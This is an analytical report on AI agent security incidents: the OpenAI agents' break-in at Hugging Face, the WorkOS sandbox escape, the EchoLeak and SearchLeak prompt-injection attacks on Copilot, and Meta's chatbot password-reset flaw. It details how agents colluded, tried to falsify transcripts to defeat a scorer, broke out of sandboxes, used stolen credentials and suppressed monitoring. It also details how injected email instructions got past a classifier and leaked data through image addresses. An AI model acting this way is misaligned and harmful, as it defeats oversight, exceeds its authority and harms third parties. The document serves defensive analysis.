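The largest attempt to count such events is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, AI safety research, the security press and online threads about production failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the collection, select the relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to enterprises. In 188 of these, an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

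They sort incidents into three groups. The largest has 137 cases of what they call real-world damage: 65 deletions, 30 disruptions to services or physical systems, 23 cases of silently corrupted or invented data, and 19 financial losses. Coding agents account for most of the deletions. Another 59 cases involve weak access controls or agents getting around restrictions, and 22 involve exposed data or secrets. The groups add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to more than one group, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so.

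The examples include PocketOS and Kiro, but also one user's complaint that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 units of a cryptocurrency between the user's own accounts, and another's that it had wiped much of a Windows computer. Neither complaint is clearly an enterprise case. In another example, a chatbot at Sears Home Services left customer records in a publicly accessible database, which sounds like an ordinary configuration mistake, not an action by an agent. Three entries each involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop. That could be a coincidence, but they seem more likely to be three versions of one story.

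Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane had announced the recovery a month before they published. Eisner (2026) similarly overstates the damage at Replit. *The Helpful Agent Problem*, also published by Cyera, says that the deletion there resulted in "complete data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data within days.

Eisner's article, published less than two weeks after the earlier study, places 219 of 500 randomly sampled cases, or 44 per cent, in a category of harm done by helpful agents. In the earlier study, the 188 cases without an attacker made up under 3 per cent of the reports collected. The gap probably comes from different definitions and a different pool of cases. Eisner describes all 219 as public incidents with "meaningful cyber impact", but one of the examples is a laboratory evaluation of an OpenAI model. The article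 notes that this evaluation involved no production breach.

Neither figure is a failure rate. Calculating one would require the number of agents in use or, better, the number of tasks they carried out, and Cyera has neither. Its 188 cases would be alarming if they came from a hundred thousand agent tasks but reassuring if they came from a billion. Public reports are also a skewed sample. A deleted database is hard to hide and makes a good story, whereas a company may fix a leaked password without telling anyone. Halamish and Tokarev themselves expect that exposures and access problems are heavily underreported. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but growing press interest would also have raised the count.

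Cyera also has a commercial interest, since it presents a later article in the same series, *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), as part of the launch of its product Agent Guardian. Many of the cases can still be checked against public sources. The collection is good evidence that agents have caused several kinds of damage without an attacker, and that deletion is prominent among the publicly known cases. But Cyera chose the definitions, and broad definitions increase the number of cases.

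Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking companies directly. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the result of a survey by the analyst firm EMA. The figure is a share of companies, so a firm that saw one stray action in a million tasks counts the same as a firm that sees them daily. An action outside an agent's intended scope may also do no harm. Hosting companies could produce better numbers. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, so it could count how many customers reverse one and compare deletions made through the API with those made by hand on the dashboard.

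## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

PocketOS's agent destroyed data belonging to the company using it, but an agent can also harm a company that never chose to use it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI didn't find evidence of its involvement until 20 July.

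Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the published version. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR warns that the model made errors and tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view.

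### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a target program, and its instructions allowed it to use only one specified vulnerability. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed-off environments without direct internet access. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most its models could do.

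Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. On 8 July an agent with such a task noticed that it could leave messages for other agents through an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, and asked for help. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and about 1,200 had joined in by 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

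The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Although OpenAI had not set up that check, the agents spent days trying to defeat it, partly by developing ways to falsify their own transcripts.

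The agents also looked outside OpenAI for information about the scorer. They reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package service, found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, and shared them on the message board. On 11 July they discovered weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, and about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI says they took under 13 hours to go from running code in one place to holding administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

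The agents took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped. The known damage was small compared with the access the agents had, partly through luck. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

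### What the agents were looking for

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers. METR concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. An AI agent assigned these labels and METR had no time to check them carefully, so the ranking is fairly uncertain. But if METR is even roughly right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

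Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part, and a third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. This reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because the models produced it before they acted, though it may not capture everything that influenced them.

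The break-in was therefore not a slip, unlike the deletion at PocketOS, which apparently was. No person ordered it, although agents gave each other orders. One agent sent other agents hundreds of assignments, and they often passed parts of the work on. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this training carried over to channels the agents improvised. That would help explain why an agent with its own task did what an unknown agent on a message board asked.

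### Two companies investigating one event

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system whose underlying model was unknown. By then the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. OpenAI had turned off such filters for the attacking agents.

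On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. Investigators traced this to an outside account where the agents had been storing files, and found Hugging Face credentials there. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation and later locked away the research model.

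The break-in was internal agent misbehaviour for OpenAI but an outside attack for Hugging Face, which would have needed to make the same repairs if a criminal gang had been responsible. Classifying threats by what starts the harm can therefore put one event in two categories, depending on which organisation is classifying it. The category also determines what a company can do. Hugging Face could revoke credentials and close flaws, but it could not switch the agents off, and for a week it did not know who could.

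OpenAI could have switched the agents off much earlier. They had been leaving each other messages through the package service since May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the service, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service, restricted access and resumed testing on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

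OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Its responders had treated the July compromise mainly as a software flaw, and they fixed that flaw. The agents still had impossible tasks, large budgets and a tendency to look for ways around obstacles, so they found another one.

### Customer records at WorkOS

The October 2026 break-in at WorkOS, which sells sign-in and user management software to other companies, needed much less skill. *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* traces the intrusion to a security researcher who was running benchmark tests with ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that probe systems for weaknesses. The agent left its test environment and on 25 October got into an internal tool that WorkOS's sales staff used to look up customers. Five days later, the agent copied records in bulk, including contact details, account histories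 and excerpts from sales calls and customers' Slack conversations.

The tool was reachable from the internet when it should not have been, accepted a predictable credential meant only for software development, and did not limit the rate of requests. WorkOS's monitoring missed the first access, and the company learned of the intrusion only after the copying had finished, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. Any competent intruder could have done the same without an agent.

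WorkOS states that nobody acted with malicious intent. The researcher came forward after the company disclosed the breach, and an independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. That is good evidence of whose agent it was. But the logs could hardly show whether the agent escaped by itself or whether the researcher really deleted the data, so both claims rest largely on the researcher's word. Whether the escape was accidental matters because people also use ARTEX for deliberate attacks. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) mentions a China-linked group and an attacker who targeted South Korean banks. Until somebody comes forward, a victim may be unable to tell an escaped test from a real attack.

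Other AI developers' agents have done this too. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a report in October 2026 on agents from several providers.

### Test agents and office agents

An ordinary office agent is much less likely than OpenAI's test agents to carry out a break-in like this one. Its task isn't to attack software, and its provider normally leaves the safety filters on. It also tends to work for minutes or hours, whereas some of the test agents ran for days alongside tens of thousands of others. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

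After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI tested. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that sells the product, and a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when many agents are running. Applied crudely to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would leave seven, and a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

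The behaviour first appeared during ordinary work, so the hacking benchmark does not fully explain it. On 8 May, in a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive links it could not open. It tried to reach them by breaking through the package service, but failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Office agents often encounter missing files and broken links. They can usually ask a user for help, which the training agents apparently could not do, but an office agent running unattended overnight is in much the same position as the training agents.

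The case therefore provides little evidence of how often office agents will attack other companies, but it is more useful as a lesson about access. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct route to the internet, but they shared a service that did, and many of them used the same credential for it. A company that runs several agents may have a similar arrangement, such as a shared folder or a common service account, through which one agent can affect the others. The company should also have a rule for stopping agents when an alert concerns their actions, even if someone has already patched the software they exploited.

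### Legal consequences

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. Once that was public, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted at the time that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Prosecutors would probably struggle with a criminal case anyway, because computer crime laws generally require a person to have gained access knowingly or intentionally.

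California took a different route when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance under state law, and he wants the court to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Because this theory concerns the danger that OpenAI created, the state may not have to show that anyone at the company meant to break into Hugging Face.

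Much of the dispute is likely to be about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's technical report attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But that report also contains the strongest evidence for the state. It records the June alert, the decision to let the run continue and the resumption of testing two days after OpenAI discovered the July compromise.

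OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI has been unusually open, and METR praised it for sharing so much. But the argument about other labs is a weak defence, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. Bonta makes a similar point, calling the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's openness may also hurt it, because its own publications are now evidence against it. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring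 alerts and disabled monitoring.

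## Hidden instructions and two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with exposed credentials and software flaws, but an outsider can also steal a company's data by writing text that the company's own agent will read. Researchers have demonstrated this repeatedly on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Two of these attacks, EchoLeak, which researchers disclosed in June 2025, and SearchLeak, which Microsoft fixed a year later, would have sent data to an attacker's server, whereas the faulty filter in early 2026 let Copilot summarise confidential emails only for employees who could already read them. There is no known case of criminals using either attack.

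### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Most software keeps instructions separate from data, and serious flaws tend to appear where it doesn't. For example, a shop's website looks up customers by sending a command to a database. If the website pastes whatever a visitor types into that command, the visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. With a parameterised query, the website sends the command and the visitor's input separately, and the database treats the input only as a name, whatever it contains.

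Language models have no equivalent. Instructions and documents reach the model in the same stream of text, and it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it. Developers add role tags that label the source of each stretch of text, such as the user or a tool, and they train models to give some roles priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The model may mistake a web page for the user's words, or it may recognize the page as outside data and follow its instructions anyway. An observer who sees only the output can't tell which happened.

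Better training can make both failures rarer, but *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models built like today's. These models convert every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and instructions and data share the same space of vectors. Unless the architecture separates instructions from data, nothing can guarantee that an attacker's text will never work as an instruction. The proof rules out only perfect prevention, so a model could still resist nearly all attacks. A large competition tested how often attacks succeed in practice on 13 models.

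Agents should also follow some of the instructions they find in documents. If an employee asks an agent to work through the requests in her manager's email, it can't do so while ignoring every instruction in the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a more flexible policy requires finding the instructions in the data and then deciding which of them to follow. It says that even defining the separation between instructions and data is an open research question.

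Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an attack by someone who cannot address the agent directly but can change something it will retrieve, such as a web page or a document. Attackers who can talk to the agent have an easier job. The planted text needs no special format, and Microsoft (2025) notes that it may be invisible to a person, such as white text on a white background.

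Microsoft's countermeasure, Spotlighting, makes outside text look different to the model. The software may put markers around the text, insert a special character between all its words, or encode it, and it tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defence, which makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes markers and labels as useful but not a hard security boundary.

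### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

An outsider's instruction is dangerous mainly because the agent carries it out with its own permissions, which the outsider lacks. This is the confused deputy problem again, which is much older than language models. Here the person using the agent's access is a stranger instead of one of its users.

The name comes from an incident that Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also Tymshare's billing records. A customer gave the name of the billing file as the place to put some optional output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler was acting with two sets of permissions, the customer's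 and its own, and had no way to specify which set it was using.

Hardy's solution was to make each request carry its own permission. A customer who named a file would also have to hand over the right to write to it, which this customer didn't have. That works for a compiler because every request has an identifiable source. It is much harder to apply to a model, whose next action may depend on the user's question, three company files and a stranger's email at once. The problem also extends to groups of agents. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could manipulate one agent into giving orders to another that has more access.

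Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that it can lead to stolen data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with this "lethal trifecta" can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out, but the theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

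Companies can easily misjudge the third part. A tool that sends email can obviously send data out, but so can anything that makes a computer request a web address. The server that receives the request can record the full address, including any text added to the end, and both Copilot attacks got data out this way. For example, an attacker who gets a password into the address of an image on his own server can read the password in the server's log.

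### EchoLeak and the unopened email

Aim Labs, a research team now called Cato AI Labs, built the EchoLeak attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by the team's head, Ravia (2025), describes how the attack begins with an email to an employee. She doesn't have to open it. The attack continues when she asks Copilot a question about her work.

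The attacker's email has to turn up when Copilot searches her emails, files and Teams chats, but the attacker doesn't know what she will ask. The researchers therefore wrote a long message covering many common workplace topics and repeated the same instructions under each, so that whichever part Copilot retrieved would include them.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, which made the message resemble an ordinary request between employees. The model then received the message alongside the company files. The instructions were to select the most sensitive information in the input and put it in a web address.

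Copilot could not send email, so the attack had to get the data out through Copilot's answer. Microsoft removed outside links from answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. Users would still have had to click a link, so the researchers used an image instead, which a browser loads automatically.

The last barrier was the page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load images. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address it was given. The employee's browser sent its request to Teams, which passed the address, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker's server. The employee might have noticed a broken image but would have had no reason to suspect the email, because its instructions also kept Copilot from citing it as a source.

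Ravia calls this a "zero-click" attack. The employee did have to use Copilot (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), but any ordinary question on a suitable topic would do. The attacker could take only what was in the model's input at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the files Copilot had retrieved. A question about a planned acquisition might therefore have exposed far more than one about the holiday policy.

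Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia knew of no setting they could have used to block the attack before then. Microsoft said no customers were affected. It was probably in the best position to know, because any stolen data would have passed through one of its own services.

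Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but it was real-world only in the sense that the researchers attacked a real product. The claim to be first also needs qualification, because on the day of the disclosure Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that the victim did not have to point the assistant at the malicious text or click on anything.

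### SearchLeak and the link to Microsoft's own site

A year later, a different team got data out of Copilot in a similar way but delivered the instructions through a link. *SearchLeak* (2026), a report from the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The attacker sends an employee the link by email, chat or any other channel. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious websites let it through.

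Copilot's search page, like many others, accepted a query as part of the web address, which lets people save or share a search. But it passed the text to the model as a prompt and ran it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore put a prompt in a link, and Copilot would run it as the employee's own request when she opened the link. In the demonstration, the prompt had Copilot look up an email and put its title into the address of an image.

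Microsoft tried to block images in Copilot's answers by wrapping the finished answer in a code block, which makes a browser display the contents as plain text. But Copilot shows its answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it, so the browser requested the image before Microsoft's software added the code block. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

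The attack again used an approved Microsoft service, in this case Bing, to get around the content security policy. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given web address, which its servers fetch. The browser was allowed to contact Bing, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server, which logged the email's title.

Stealing an email's title can be enough to take over an account, because many services put a login code in the subject line. An attacker who already had an employee's password for another service could trigger a code and then use the link to steal it. A single click could therefore lead to a stolen account, and so to human compromise. A web address can hold only a limited amount of text, and the attack Varonis sets out in detail takes only an email title. Varonis adds that an attacker could have used the same method to reach calendar entries, salary information and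 other files that Copilot had indexed.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the 4 June advisory, states that the company had "fully mitigated" the flaw and that customers do not need to do anything. It lists the flaw as not exploited. Varonis published its report eleven days later.

### How the two attacks differ

EchoLeak needed no action beyond normal use of Copilot, while SearchLeak needed a click. That helps explain why EchoLeak scored higher for severity on the standard ten-point scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives EchoLeak 9.3. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 but still rated it critical.

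The scores probably understate the severity of SearchLeak. Its attacker could choose what to search for, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to wait for an employee to ask a useful question. It was also easy to get employees to click the link, because they learn to check whether a link leads to a trusted site, and this one did. Varonis advises users to look out for long, encoded search terms in links to Microsoft services, but few people will do that, and many legitimate links look similar.

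Both attacks relied on conventional flaws to get the data out. EchoLeak exploited an incomplete link filter and a Teams service that fetched addresses for anyone. SearchLeak exploited the late wrapping and a Bing service that also fetched addresses for anyone. Security engineers call the flaw in these two services server-side request forgery, a type of flaw that is more than a decade old.

The two flaws differ most in how the instructions reached Copilot. EchoLeak is a clear case of indirect prompt injection, because Copilot retrieved the instructions as data, in an email. SearchLeak used a link to put its instructions where the user's own request normally goes. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have ignored EchoLeak's email but could still have followed SearchLeak's prompt, since nothing marked it as someone else's. Both still count as external exploitation. An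 intruder in the employee's account could have asked Copilot for the data directly, without using these flaws.

Microsoft has published little about its fixes. After EchoLeak, according to Reddy and Gujral, it began removing the unusual links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. In its SearchLeak advisory, Microsoft does not say what it changed. It could have stopped running prompts from links, cleaned up answers before displaying them, closed the route through Bing, or done all three. Varonis writes that every step in the chain was necessary, so any one of these changes would have stopped this particular attack.

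### Whether a patch can fix prompt injection

To a customer, both flaws look like ordinary software flaws. Researchers reported them privately, Microsoft fixed them on its own servers, and the public heard about them afterwards. If prompt injection flaws were always handled this way, companies could leave them to their vendors.

SearchLeak supports that view better than EchoLeak does. Microsoft can permanently fix all three of SearchLeak's steps, including the entry point, because a page can wait for the user to press a key before it runs a prompt from a link. Microsoft can also fix the filter and the Teams route that EchoLeak exploited, but it can't permanently close EchoLeak's entry point, because Copilot has to read incoming email to be useful and a classifier trained on the researchers' wording may miss the next attacker's. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection whatever the visitor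 types, but nobody has an equivalent defence for emails that a model reads.

Willison observes that vendors usually respond to such reports by blocking the route by which data could leave. Microsoft defends this approach. It designs its systems assuming that some injections will succeed, tries to prevent them from doing harm, and says it looks for variants of each reported flaw. This strategy is sound because a model that follows an attacker's instruction cannot leak data if it has no way to send it out.

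Events since then show how hard it is to carry out. The list of approved image sites that Ravia published in June 2025 already included Bing, the service that Varonis used a year later. Varonis had also previously found that a prompt could be put in a link in the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that this worked in the business version. In August 2026 Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

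In December 2026 the EchoLeak team disclosed ReLeak, three more attacks that start with an unopened email. As in EchoLeak, Copilot retrieves the email when the employee makes an ordinary request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot runs. Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November. The researchers know of no real attacks. They are the "hackers" in Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), which has a headline about a "campaign" that looks to steal victims' data. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the researchers concluded "too little progress has been made".

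EchoLeak and ReLeak both begin with a stranger giving Copilot instructions by email. This was still possible eighteen months and several patches after EchoLeak. Microsoft can patch each attack, but so far it has not been able to patch the injection itself. That is stronger evidence that the problem is unpatchable than repeated discoveries alone. Researchers find new flaws in web browsers every month, yet most people consider browsers patchable. The teams that found the two Copilot flaws also work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they have good reason to keep looking.

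The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes much the same position. David C, one of its technical directors, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but in his view a company can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a model, and should consider not using one for a job if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

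David C recommends safeguards that limit what the system can do and do not depend on a model. He is wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword an instruction, and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. His main worry is that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became common because developers built many websites that were vulnerable to it before they took it seriously. It took about a decade of break-ins to change their habits.

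In its developer guidance, Microsoft likewise says to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable. Microsoft and the government agency therefore largely agree about the injection, but it is still an open question how much of an agent's usefulness a company should give up to contain it.

### Removing one part of the trifecta

The most dependable way to prevent this kind of theft is to ensure that an agent never has access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out at the same time. Any of the three can be removed, each with a different drawback.

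A company could keep untrusted content away from the agent. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default and use outside messages only when the user asks for them. This would have stopped EchoLeak in most cases, because an employee's question about company policy would not have brought in a stranger's email. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, whose instructions came in a link. Outside content could also still get through, because a supplier's PDF looks like a company document once somebody saves it in a shared folder.

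Restricting access to private data is more thorough. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, Copilot could not open company files while summarising a stranger's email. That would block EchoLeak completely, but it would also stop Copilot from checking a customer's complaint against the contract for an employee, which is the sort of task companies buy it for.

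For an assistant that mainly answers questions, the least disruptive defence is to stop its answers from loading anything from outside. Employees would lose some pictures and previews, but both EchoLeak and SearchLeak would have failed at the last step. The rule has to cover services that fetch addresses on request, including the vendor's own. The code that enforces it also has to work as described. One of the ReLeak attacks got data out of an environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocked outgoing traffic.

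Asking the user to approve any data sent out is a weaker version of the same idea. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to send it. This protects against malicious emails, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak involved no message to approve because the browser made the request automatically.

More ambitious designs try to keep all three parts and control how they combine. Microsoft has developed one called FIDES, based on information-flow control, in which software outside the model tracks where data came from and where it may go. An agent could then read a stranger's email and a confidential contract but not send the contract's contents to an address supplied in the email. The check doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but somebody has to label the data and write the rules, and many companies have never worked out who should see which data.

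None of this addresses harm that doesn't involve sending data out. An agent that can delete a database could do so on a stranger's instruction, so the actions it can take need limits as well.

Customers can also create ways for data to leak that vendors cannot close. Willison is most concerned about people who connect tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An employee might connect one tool that reads the company's files and another that browses the web. Each could pass a security review by itself, but together they give the agent the whole trifecta. A company therefore has to review what the agent can do with all its tools connected. Sometimes a single tool is enough, as with GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public comments that anyone can write, open private code and publish changes.

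## Direct attacks on Instagram's support chatbot and McKinsey's assistant

Copilot takes requests only from a company's own staff, so EchoLeak's attacker had to leave instructions in an email and wait for Copilot to read them. Customer support agents are open to the public, so an attacker can ask them directly. In spring 2026, intruders took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot for password resets. In February 2026, a security firm reached the database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, without asking the assistant anything. In both cases the decisive flaw was in the ordinary software around the model, although news reports treated them as attacks on AI.

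### The authority Meta gave its chatbot

People who lose an Instagram account have long struggled to get help. The security journalist Krebs (2026) quotes a blog's estimate that recovering a valuable account can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. Meta responded with more automation, and its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credited AI with making recovery faster. It reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 per cent in the US and Canada that year.

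In March 2026 Meta began rolling out its AI support assistant worldwide. Meta (2026) announced that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish", usually reply within five seconds, and be able to reset passwords and update profile settings. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, also lists changing contact information and helping people regain access to an account. Some of these actions would come to Instagram later than Facebook, but Meta had already started offering the assistant, in selected cases in two countries, to people locked out of either service.

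Supporting locked-out users makes the design much riskier. An agent helping a signed-in user can use that user's permissions, but a locked-out user has none. The agent has to use Meta's own access to accounts instead, so Meta must first verify that the person asking owns the account.

### The missing check

A video that circulated on Telegram showed the attack. The attacker used a VPN to make his computer appear to be near the account owner's home, apparently to avoid triggering Instagram's automatic protections. He started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant, and gave it the target's username and an email address of his own. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reproduces the message, which began "Just link my new email address". The assistant sent a code to the new address. After the attacker typed the code into the chat, a button appeared that let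 him choose a new password.

The code showed only that the attacker could read mail at the address he had just supplied, not that he owned the account. If Meta had sent the code to the address already on file, he would not have received it.

Meta gave its explanation in letters to state attorneys general. According to the one Nebraska received, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the software should have compared the address with the one on the account and rejected the request when they differed. "A bug in a separate code path" meant that it sent a reset link anyway. (The video shows a code, not a link, but the missing check is the same.)

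Two-factor authentication, the second check at sign-in, protected the accounts that used it. Attackers could request resets for those accounts too, as Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* notes, but could not then log in. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, reported that changing the email address also let them complete the second check. The article probably confuses that check with the code in the video, because Meta and the attackers agree that the method failed against these accounts.

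### The accounts taken and Meta's response

The best-known hijacked accounts were the Obama White House's dormant account and that of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. The intruders defaced both with pro-Iranian images. The cosmetics chain Sephora also lost its account. Other intruders wanted short usernames, which collectors buy, and the people behind the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied a further claim that world leaders' accounts were hijacked, according to Information Age's *Hackers use Meta AI to hijack Instagram accounts*.

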